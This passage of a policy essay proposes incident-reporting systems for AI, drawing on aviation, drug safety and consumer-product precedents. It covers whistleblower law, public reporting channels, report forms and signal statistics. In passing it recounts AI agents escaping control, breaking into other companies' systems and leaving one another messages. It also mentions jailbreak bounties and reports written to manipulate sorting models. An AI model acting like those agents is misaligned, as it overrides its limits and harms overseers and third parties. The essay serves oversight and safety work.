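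| EU Regulation 376/2014 | The reporter from the employer, and from state proceedings that rest only on the report | Wilful misconduct, serious disregard of an obvious risk, matters for national criminal law |
| US Patient Safety Act | The hospital's analysis from courts and regulators | Medical records, reports the law requires, some evidence of crimes |

### Whether protection shelters wrongdoing

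Any of these schemes can hide something that the public or a victim has good reason to know. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died in an accident at El Paso, Texas, and the case was accepted into the Aviation Safety Action Program. An FAA inspector complained, which led to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), the audit report, called the programme potentially valuable but found that weak guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse". The auditors advised the FAA to make clear that the programme is not an amnesty, according to AINonline's *DOT IG* (2009).

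Defenders of confidential reporting answer that the exclusions keep out the worst conduct. But the exclusions work only if somebody applies them, and a committee that included an FAA inspector let the El Paso case through. NASA's arrangement is safer on this point because it excludes all accidents, so the committee has nothing to negotiate.

They also answer that the law can protect a report without protecting the facts in it. A patient's lawyer cannot read the hospital's analysis but can still obtain the chart and question the nurse. An equivalent rule for AI would shield an engineer's candid account of why a test went wrong but still let a court obtain the agent's logs.

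That answer is weaker for AI than for medicine, because a patient knows which hospital to sue, while an organisation that has not noticed an AI agent in its systems will not ask for the logs. A privilege for AI reports should therefore depend on the company keeping its logs and notifying the people affected.

### Why AI companies are not like pilots

Reporting a slip helps protect a pilot's licence. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so they have more to fear from their employer than from the state. Fines and lawsuits over AI incidents mostly fall on companies, so a waiver of penalties modelled on aviation's would benefit a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina in CircleID, thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI providers such a waiver after the summer's escapes.

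Removing names also protects people less in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide which airline a report concerns by deleting its name, because many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone who knew OpenAI's systems would have recognized the company from a description of agents leaving one another messages in a shared service. If only eight people knew about an event, their manager can also narrow the search for the reporter to those eight.

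Aviation also has a scheme for companies, which is the closer precedent. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* explains that the FAA can spare an airline a penalty if the airline reports and corrects a violation, but can refuse if it doubts that the airline is fit to operate. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* adds that the airline must come forward before the FAA learns of the violation. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers companies that design and build aircraft, which resemble AI developers more than airlines do.

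Southwest Airlines showed how a company can misuse the offer. In March 2007 it disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, although the airline flew the planes on another 1,451 flights before inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

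### Testing three offers to companies

One proposal is to give companies immunity when they report near misses. Suppose a report would reveal a violation that carries a fine V. As before, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine for not reporting and C is the cost of disclosure. Reporting costs V + C, and silence costs p × (V + F + C) on average. If both fines are $1 million, disclosure costs $200,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, reporting costs $1.2 million and silence costs $440,000 on average. If the regulator waives V for companies that report, reporting costs only $200,000, which is less than silence.

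The waiver fails if disclosure is expensive. If C is $5 million, reporting costs $5 million even with the waiver, while staying silent costs $1.4 million. This is roughly the situation in California, where SB 53's fines are small and a developer has more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers. A waiver would be worth far more in Europe, where the maximum fines are much larger.

Another proposal would keep reports out of court, which lowers C. Congress did this for cyberattack reports in a 2022 law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, and regulators generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained only from the report. Other records remain available. The same rule would suit AI reports, and it would address a worry for company lawyers: a report of a near miss proves that the company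 knew about the hazard, and plaintiffs could use that proof against the company if the hazard later hurts someone.

The rule would not remove the other risks of disclosure. Customers could still leave, and a plaintiff who learned of an incident from the news could still ask for the logs. The rule also should not reduce what a company owes people it has harmed.

The third proposal is a safe harbour that a company earns by reporting quickly and completely. Cruise would not have earned it, because its reports left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. OpenAI's case is harder. Even if it had promptly reported the July takeover of its internal service, its repair would still have failed within days. But unlike Southwest, which knew its planes had missed their checks, OpenAI seems to have believed it had fixed the problem.

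A sensible rule would waive the penalty for the takeover the company reported, since it made the repair in good faith, but leave the later break-in fully punishable. If the waiver also covered later harm, a company could protect itself from punishment for a risky test by reporting the first warning sign. If a failed repair cancelled the waiver, companies would delay reporting until they were sure the repair had worked, and the early warning would be lost.

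### Protecting AI employees

Employees need their own protection when the company decides not to report. OpenAI once told departing staff in their exit papers that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, listed whistleblower protections and legal protection for outside evaluators among the main ways to make AI companies more transparent.

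SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who raise a concern because they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Developers may not retaliate against these employees or silence them by contract. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report.

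The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to discover an escaped agent may not qualify. Contractors are excluded, including the staff of testing firms such as Irregular. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors.

SB 53 also limits its protection to employees who take their concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, so the two people who told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks could not have relied on that protection. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office runs the state's reporting portal.

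California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of any law, and an agent's intrusion into another company's servers could well be illegal. But a near miss inside the company usually breaks no law, so to be protected, an engineer who wanted to warn the state about the takeover of 5 July would have had to argue that it posed a catastrophic risk.

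The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and trainees as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People who go to the press are protected only in some cases, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Because the Directive covers breaches of law, it too does little for someone reporting a lawful but dangerous test. The AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it but would struggle to enforce European protections against a Californian employer.

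US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors across the AI industry who report a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A report could qualify even if the danger was not catastrophic or no law was broken. An employee dismissed for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to waive these rights.

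All these laws offer a remedy only after the employer has retaliated, and a lawsuit can take years. NASA's system makes retaliation less likely because the employer does not learn who filed. A confidential AI channel could also return the identifying strip to the reporter, and it could accept reports from contractors and product engineers as well as safety staff. Because so few people would know about each event, the channel would also have to withhold details or wait to publish until it could combine several similar reports.

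## Opening the channel to users, researchers, journalists and the public

Laws that protect employees don't help people outside the company who encounter its AI system. A user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot doesn't risk a job by reporting it, but probably doesn't know that anyone besides the developer would want to hear about it. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help such people report, for example when they lack the technical knowledge to describe what went wrong. Medicine and product safety have taken reports from the public for years.

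### Patients who report side effects

British health professionals have reported suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme since 1964, and patients have been able to report directly since October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 patient reports from the first two years with 20,949 from professionals.

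Patients typically used 45 words to describe a reaction, and professionals used 15. In a sample the researchers read closely, 47% of patients described how the reaction had affected them, compared with 12% of professionals. Some patients also gave evidence about whether the drug was responsible. 26% said the reaction eased when they stopped taking the drug, and 7% said it came back when they started again. Professionals more often reported reactions that had put someone in hospital or killed them.

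The two groups mostly reported different problems. Only about a tenth of the combinations of drug and reaction appeared in both sets of reports. The researchers then looked for signals, meaning drugs with unusually many reports of a particular reaction. Combining the two sets produced 508 signals that neither had produced alone, but 186 signals from the professionals' reports disappeared because the extra reports changed the background rate. The combined set pointed to 47 serious reactions that were missing from the drugs' official product information, but lost eight that the professionals' reports had revealed. A regulator can avoid such losses by also analysing the professionals' reports separately. The study did not check whether regulators acted on the signals.

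In a 2009 survey of 2,028 adults, only 8.5% had heard of the scheme. Almost half of the patients who had reported had learned about it from a pharmacy. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* reports similar awareness there, at 10.4%. Patients took a median of 104 days to report, compared with 28 for professionals, although most patient reports did not give the dates needed to calculate the delay.

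Avery and colleagues also surveyed patients who had used the scheme. About 61% would have liked feedback on their report, but only a third expected any. Almost all said they would report again, so the lack of feedback had not put them off, though people who answer a survey about reporting are probably more willing to report than most. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* summarises a Canadian study of 15 patients, in which the obstacles to reporting included a lack of feedback and confusion about which symptoms the drug had caused.

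AI users have no pharmacist to tell them where to report, so the product itself should include a reporting link. Many chatbots already have a complaint button, but it sends complaints only to the company. A regulator could require that button to include an option to send a copy to the receiving body, with the conversation attached if the user agrees. This would also help with delayed reports. A patient can still name the drug after 104 days, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the model and deleted the logs.

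### SaferProducts.gov

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects and publishes complaints about products. It opened its database, SaferProducts.gov, in March 2011 after Congress ordered the agency to make reports of harm searchable. Before that, the public rarely saw complaints about a product unless the company recalled it.

Anyone who reports must describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer, give a date and contact details, and confirm that the account is true. The CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer, normally within five working days, and publishes it ten working days later. Publication can take five more days if the manufacturer disputes the report or if the report lacks a model or serial number. The manufacturer can have a reply published next to the report. It can also claim that the report is materially inaccurate, but it must prove this, and CPSC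 guidance favours correcting a report over leaving it out.

GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), an audit for Congress, examined the first four months. Manufacturers made 223 claims of inaccuracy, and the CPSC fully accepted 149 of them. In 119 of those, the reporter had named the wrong manufacturer. Industry representatives wanted to limit reporting to people with first-hand knowledge and to require model numbers. The CPSC resisted both because firefighters and doctors often report other people's injuries and not every consumer can find a model number.

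AI users would name the wrong company even more often, since the operator of a tutoring app may not disclose whose model it uses. Users usually cannot see which model version they used either. A receiving body could let users name only the app, then require the app's operator to identify the model and forward the report to its developer.

The database now receives about 10,000 reports a year and fewer than 200 claims of inaccuracy, according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement*. These reports still cover only a small share of injuries. Consumer Federation of America's *Joint Comments* (2026), written with two other consumer groups, notes that nursery products alone are associated with more than 70,000 emergency-room injuries a year among children under five. The groups blame low awareness and a link that is hard to find. Visitors to the CPSC's home page have to scroll down and click through several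 menus to reach the reporting site. The groups want a prominent link, an app that scans barcodes, and reporting tools on the websites of online shops.

### The case of "Company Doe"

In September 2011, a local government agency in Maryland told the CPSC about a baby who had died in an Ergobaby carrier. The report called it a "sudden infant death from the infant carrier", but the medical examiner had been unable to determine the manner of death. After Ergobaby objected, the CPSC rewrote the report twice, and the company sued to keep the third version out of the database.

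During the lawsuit, Ergobaby learned that the ambulance crew had found a foreign body in the baby's airway. The CPSC's expert then agreed that this had caused the injury, but still would not rule out a link to the carrier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sided with the company in *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum* (2012). According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds that CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012), the judge put the odds of a link at "significantly lower than a coin flip" and called the decision to publish arbitrary.

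The public could not follow the case because the judge had let Ergobaby sue as "Company Doe", sealed most of the record and blacked out crucial passages of the decision. The advocacy group Public Citizen and two other consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. The government also appealed but dropped its challenge, according to KSL's *Ergobaby is 'Company Doe' in product safety case*. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that sealing the case had violated the public's First Amendment right of access, as Justia's *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014) summarises, and the lower court opened the record.

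Ergobaby was right to object to the original wording, which stated a cause that nobody had established. The report came from a public agency, so limiting the database to official sources would not have prevented the error. The cause of a death linked to a chatbot would be even harder to establish, because an autopsy cannot show how a conversation affected someone. An AI database could publish what the reporter saw, add the developer's reply and list the cause as undetermined until somebody has investigated. It would also need to remove private details, since people tell chatbots things they would never write in a product complaint.

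### Researchers who find flaws

Outside researchers find problems by testing systems deliberately, often before anyone gets hurt. In software, they report them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period, often 90 days, whether or not the fix is ready. The deadline keeps the maker from suppressing the report. If a flaw affects many products, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the makers.

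AI researchers have borrowed this procedure. In July 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal text from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI at the end of August and published the finding 90 days later.

Many flaws never get that far. Longpre and Appel say that some researchers do not report flaws because they fear legal trouble or do not know whom to tell. A developer's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which are ordinary ways of testing a model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, proposes a standard flaw report to go with its coordination centre. The report lists the system tested, the time of the test, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy that the output breaks and tags for triage.

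The flaw report also differs from a software bug report in recording how often the bad output appears. A software bug usually occurs every time someone follows the same steps, but a model may give a dangerous answer to a question once and refuse to answer the next nine times. A developer who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal could wrongly dismiss the report.

The paper also recommends that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules of engagement. This would remove one obstacle, but developers would still write the rules, and prosecutors or other companies could still act against researchers. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but research on bias or harmful advice less clearly counts as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright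 Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such research, partly because it thought the obstacles came from other laws and from companies' terms.

Developers have been more willing to pay bounties than to make the other changes. Anthropic began paying outsiders in 2024 for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 for one that worked on biological weapons questions, but chose the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. Google launched an AI bounty programme that October but excluded jailbreaks, asking people to report them through the product. Longpre and Appel wanted bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They also wanted researchers to be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer fixed the problem, which an ordinary company email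 address does not allow.

The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki did not need the company's permission, because the evidence was on a public website. OpenAI said it had not seen their report. A coordination centre could have passed it on and set a date for publication. But a 90-day wait before publication makes sense only for a flaw that attackers could exploit if they knew about it. If an agent has already broken into somebody's system, the centre should tell the victim at once.

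### Journalists and the databases built on their work

Journalists hear about incidents from people who would not approach a regulator, and they have to protect those sources. Few journalists will fill in a government form, so the body that receives incident reports should also read the news and open its own file when a story describes a possible incident. Volunteers and the OECD already collect AI incidents from news stories.

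| Collection | What it includes | How cases arrive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | People submit published reports, and editors review them |
| AIAAIC repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Mostly from the media, with submissions from the public |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards under the OECD's definitions | The OECD monitors reputable news outlets |

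Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident records. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, while the AIAAIC repository, the other main volunteer collection, held hundreds of incidents. The AI Incident Database's editors decide by hand whether a new article describes an incident they already have. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that ranks existing incidents by how closely their descriptions match the article. One of the paper's examples is a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at Amazon. One headline reported 54 workers treated and another reported 24 sent to hospital, so a system that relied on those numbers alone could record two accidents.

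News coverage is a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs. Reporters prefer surprising and controversial stories, and the database's articles are almost all in English. A few contributors have each submitted hundreds of articles, so their interests affect what it contains. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. An unfair hiring program is unlikely to appear if its victims never learn that it was unfair.

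News articles also rarely explain what failed inside a system. The database's editors tried to fill this gap by recording statements from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents. Most were reactions from victims, legislators and others, or quotes that journalists had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. In these statements, the companies promised improvement but did not say what they had learned.

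The same study found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One company had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and legislators took up the issue. These percentages are uncertain because there are so few cases, and they measure public reaction as much as company conduct. Still, they suggest that publicity alone will not get a company to explain itself.

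McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that companies are reluctant to share incidents because they fear lawsuits. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build a network of shared databases, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped.

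McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because governments already collect reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less. That is probably the easiest place to start and would cover break-ins like July's, but it would leave out discrimination and dangerous advice. Users are often the first to notice these problems, and the frontier AI laws in California and New York mostly don't cover them either.

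### Public routes under the AI laws

Anyone can submit a report through California's portal, but under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. The yearly summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so public reports it does not review are not even counted there. The law also exempts all these reports from public records requests and does not require the office to reply to the people who submit them.

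The form suits a developer better than a bystander. It must include questions about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved a model in internal use. Hugging Face could have described the July break-in on the day it published, but it could not have answered the second question then because it did not know whose model had attacked it. California could fix much of this cheaply by accepting "unknown" as an answer, requiring someone to look at every public report, and telling the person who filed it what the office decided.

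Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the EU AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require it to answer the complainant. European data protection law does require an answer, and a job applicant whose data a hiring program misused may get further by complaining under that law. Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the applicant has little to complain about under that Act unless the program does something the Act bans outright.

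For general-purpose models, the Act gives a formal right to complain to the AI Office only to "downstream providers", companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to risks. Ordinary users can write to the office, but they have no equivalent right under the Act.

### False, coordinated and machine-written reports

Any open channel will receive some nonsense. James Laidler, an American doctor, tested the US vaccine-reporting system by claiming that a flu shot had turned its recipient into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, but staff later contacted him about it and deleted it with his permission. They could do this because they had his contact details, which is a good reason to ask for them even if the receiving body never publishes them.

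Coordinated campaigns are harder to handle by phone. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including over 7 million that one college student had submitted using software and invented names. In a policy consultation, the number of comments may seem to show public opinion. An incident channel can make flooding less rewarding by never ranking a hazard on the number of reports alone. It can also group near-identical reports and check a few from each group before giving the rest any weight.

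Reports written with AI can be detailed and convincing but false, so staff should ask for something they can check, such as steps that reproduce the fault, rather than ban such reports. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many plausible but false reports written with AI. Yet a few months earlier they had fixed dozens of real bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools. A ban would have excluded reports of those bugs, and it would also shut out people who use a chatbot to write in a second language.

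Developers often have a log of the conversation behind an AI incident, so these reports can be checked in a way that most consumer complaints can't. If a report includes the conversation's identifier, the receiving body can ask the developer to confirm within a few days that the exchange took place. The developer has an interest in denying embarrassing reports, so the body would need the power to inspect the logs itself. There may be no log if the person ran the model on their own machine.

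Strict entry requirements would keep out many true reports along with the false ones. The US Government Accountability Office found that only 38% of reports in the first four months of SaferProducts.gov contained everything the law required for publication. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which runs the site, kept the others for its own staff to read. The people running an AI reporting channel can likewise accept incomplete or anonymous reports as leads, and ask for contact details and evidence before publishing anything or accusing a company.

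## Designing the report form and finding patterns in the reports

A body that accepts incomplete reports still has to decide which questions to put on its form. People put off filling in a long form, or guess at answers they do not have yet. A short form is quick to fill in, but analysts may later miss a pattern because half the reporters never named the AI model.

### Four forms compared

California's SB 53 sets the shortest list of required details. The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could fill this in within minutes. But the law does not require the form to cover the model's name, the harm or the suspected cause. Unless developers volunteer these details, an analyst can sort the reports by little more than date.

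Three other forms are much more detailed. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft in five parts. Dixon and Frase (2025) propose nine components in *AI Incidents*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The OECD's 2025 framework has 29 criteria.

| Form | How it identifies the system | Causes | People harmed |
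|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only whether the use was internal | Not required | Not required |
| European Commission | Registration number, version, serial number | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | Estimated number of users affected |
| Dixon and Frase | The developer's documents on the system, the model and its data | Technical factors, and others such as misuse or weak governance | Who they are, how many were exposed, how the harm was distributed |
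| OECD | Context of use, autonomy, other AI systems involved | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance and human error | Groups such as children, trade unions and businesses |

Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A brief description is enough to decide whether to investigate an incident, but comparing hundreds of incidents requires standard categories, which the CSET and OECD lists provide. Much of the information needed to fill in those categories is not available on the first day. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it had not yet identified the model involved, so it could not have attached the model's documentation.

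Staged reports ease this trade-off. On the Commission's form, a company marks its report as initial, follow-up or final. An initial report gives a preliminary account, the steps the company has taken and the date of its next report. The company can leave root causes for the final report. It can also close a case as "non-reportable" if the incident turns out not to meet the legal test, so it has less reason to delay reporting while its lawyers decide. According to the form, filing it is not an admission that the system failed.

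The form also has separate boxes for when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when it realised it had to report. A regulator needs all three to check whether a company met a deadline that runs from awareness. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission does not define the "end date" of an incident, which could mean the day the harm stopped or the day somebody fixed the system.

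Counting only the "users affected" is a more serious weakness. A hiring program may harm applicants, but its user is the employer. Some other boxes, such as those for batch number and firmware version, suit a physical product better than an online service. The European Commission said it was seeking to align with the OECD's framework, which covers affected people much more fully.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate form. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published it in November 2025, and its fields follow the Code of Practice. The Code calls for the chain of events, the model's part in it and, eventually, a root-cause analysis. The Code also covers related patterns the developer has noticed, including near misses, which the form for high-risk systems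 does not mention.

### A first report, filled in

Suppose a home-care agency uses an AI agent to plan its nurses' visits. One morning a patient's daughter phones to ask why nobody came the day before. The manager finds that the agent has been cancelling visits, switches it off and fills in a report form. The form has a column for marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues suggest.

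| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of report | Initial; next report on 13 March | Known |
| Who is reporting | Operations manager at the agency (deployer) | Known |
| What happened | The scheduling agent cancelled home visits without telling staff | Known |
| When it happened | 4 to 6 March | Estimated |
| When staff noticed | 6 March, 9:40 | Known |
| Harm | One patient in hospital after missing an insulin injection | Known |
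| People affected | 14 patients | Estimated |
| System | Visit-planning app, version 5.2 | Known |
| Underlying model | | Unknown |
| Suspected cause | The agent took some visits for duplicates | Estimated |
| Is it still happening? | Not here; other agencies use the same app | Known |
| Logs saved | Yes | Known |
| Others told | The app's supplier | Known |

The manager could do this in 15 minutes. A week later, a follow-up report under the same reference number might name the model and raise the number of patients from 14 to 31. The final report might explain that an update had led the agent to treat two patients at one address as the same person. A form that required this explanation on the first day would have delayed a warning to the other agencies.

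Members of the public need an even shorter form. Dixon and Frase suggest asking them only for essentials, such as a description of the incident, the AI system and the circumstances. The daughter could supply all of these if the form accepted "the agency's computer" as the name of the system.

### Triage

NASA's aviation reporting system deals with urgent hazards first. Its analysts then combine reports of the same event and code each record so that others can search for it, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a 2025 accident. In the home-care case, someone should phone the app's supplier the same day, before anyone checks for duplicates or assigns categories.

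Duplicates still matter, because the hospital, the daughter and a local newspaper may all report the same event. Analysts should link these reports rather than delete the extras, because the hospital knows how ill the patient became and the daughter knows when the nurse failed to arrive. The Commission's form helps because it has a box for other authorities that have already received a report.

A database should also record events separately from faults. If the same update cancelled visits at five agencies, the database would hold five events linked to one fault. Analysts could then count either one without deciding whether a recurring fault is one incident or many.

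The form needs two severity codes, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could have occurred. With only the first, every near miss would rank lowest. FAA inspectors rate near-collisions by the risk of a collision, from A (critical) to E (unknown potential). Dixon and Frase add measures of severity, including whether anyone can undo the harm, how long it lasted and whether people had a choice about being exposed to the system.

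Urgent cases also have to stand out from routine ones. Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft may be on a collision course, but the alerts look and sound the same however serious the conflict is. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites an estimate that 81–87% of them are nuisance alerts, which may make controllers respond poorly to the critical ones. An AI reporting office that marked every report "high priority" would create the same problem for its staff.

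Coding the cause is harder because experts have drawn up different lists of categories, some for why a system failed and others for the harm. Sidhu and colleagues think a database can use several lists, since they help answer different questions. The AI Incident Database uses several, but its editors have not applied any one list to the whole collection. One list lets coders mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when a report contains only a guess.

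Categories also go out of date. A list of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other". Staff should keep the original text of each report so they can recode it later.

Finally, someone has to send the report to whoever can fix the problem. The home-care report should go to the health regulator, the app's supplier and, once known, the model's developer. The developer needs the technical details but not the patient's name.

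### Using language models to sort reports

A language model can process thousands of reports overnight, suggest codes and group accounts of the same event. The FAA has used an AI model to categorise controllers' reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near Washington. The model identified sensible themes, such as missed warnings and approaches to one particular runway, but the NTSB gives no figure for its accuracy.

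Published tests with older language models gave mixed results. Tikayat Ray and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read reports from NASA's aviation system and name the human-factors problem in each, such as confusion or distraction. It agreed with NASA's analysts 61% of the time. Li and colleagues (2024), in *AE-GPT*, trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick out medical problems from US vaccine reports. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses items or invents them. It scored 0.70 when its answers had to match the experts' wording exactly and 0.82 when partial matches counted.

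Models have improved much since then, so a receiving body could probably do better now than these figures suggest. It should still run its own test. Two people could independently code a few hundred reports, and staff could compare the model's answers with the two people's. If the two people agree on only 70% of the causes, a model that matches one of them 70% of the time may be about as good as a second person.

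AI reports also raise problems that aviation reports do not. The company that made the sorting model may be the subject of a report, and it should not receive confidential accounts of its own failures through its own service. A report may also quote text written to manipulate models, which could cause the sorting model to mislabel the report. Safety filters may block details of an attack, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Running an open-weight model on the receiving body's own machines would avoid the confidentiality problem and possibly the filters, but not the manipulation. It is therefore safer to let a model move a report up the queue than to let it close one that nobody has read.

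### The proportional reporting ratio

Once the reports have codes, analysts can look for combinations that turn up unusually often. Drug regulators have long done this with the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. Applied to AI models, the formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of fault X on model A, and b is the number of all other reports on model A. For all the other models together, c is the number of reports of fault X and d is the number of other reports. Suppose the database holds 10,000 reports:

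| | Fault X | Other faults | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other models | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

Fault X makes up 10% of the reports on model A (20 of 200) and about 1% of the reports on other models (100 of 9,800), a ratio of 9.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the fault made up the same share of reports in both groups.

Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in 2001. They treated a combination as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 133. They applied these tests to 15 new drugs in Britain's Yellow Card data and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% (80 signals) needed further evaluation.

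An AI database would produce similar false leads. A model that many hospitals use will attract a high share of reports about medical errors even if it makes fewer of them than competing models. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing models only within the same kind of use, if the form records what people were using the model for.

The ratio can also change while the fault stays the same. Each row below makes one change to the original example and keeps the reports on other models unchanged.

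| Change | Reports of fault X on model A | All reports on model A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 | 9.8 |
| Press coverage triples the reports of fault X | 60 | 240 | 24.5 |
| The 20 reports turn out to describe only 5 events | 5 | 185 | 2.6 |
| Users send 1,800 more complaints about other things | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

The press coverage only made people more likely to report the fault, but an analyst might conclude that it had become more than twice as serious a problem. An analyst can check for this by looking at when the events happened. If most of the 40 extra reports describe events from before the story appeared, the story probably prompted them. The last row is more worrying, because a flood of complaints about, say, a price rise would completely hide a real hazard. Excluding complaints unrelated to safety from the calculation would prevent this.

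### Why a signal is not a rate

The proportional reporting ratio compares reports with other reports, so it does not show how often a fault occurs. For that, analysts need a denominator, a measure of how much people use each model. Suppose model A handled 400 million conversations in the period and the other models together handled a billion. Model A then had 0.05 reports of fault X per million conversations, and the others had 0.1. Model A's ratio of 9.8 is high because its users report few other faults, even though it had half as many reports of fault X per conversation as the other models.

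Even the figure of 0.05 per million covers only reported events, and many go unreported. Comparing such rates between models is fair only if their users are about equally likely to report a fault. The signal is still worth checking, because model A's users may not know where to report.

Few published figures on AI incidents include a denominator, such as the number of test runs. Anthropic provides one, and its three break-ins amount to one for every 47,000 runs. California claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times but does not give a denominator, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a high rate. NHTSA's car crash figures had the same problem because it published them without the miles driven.

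Developers know how much their models are used, and a regulator could require them to report it every quarter for each model and broad type of use. Conversations would be a reasonable measure for a chatbot. For agents, hours of operation would be better, since one task may last a minute and another a day. Companies may consider exact figures commercially sensitive, but a range such as "100 to 200 million conversations" is precise enough to show a tenfold difference.

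### The rotavirus vaccine

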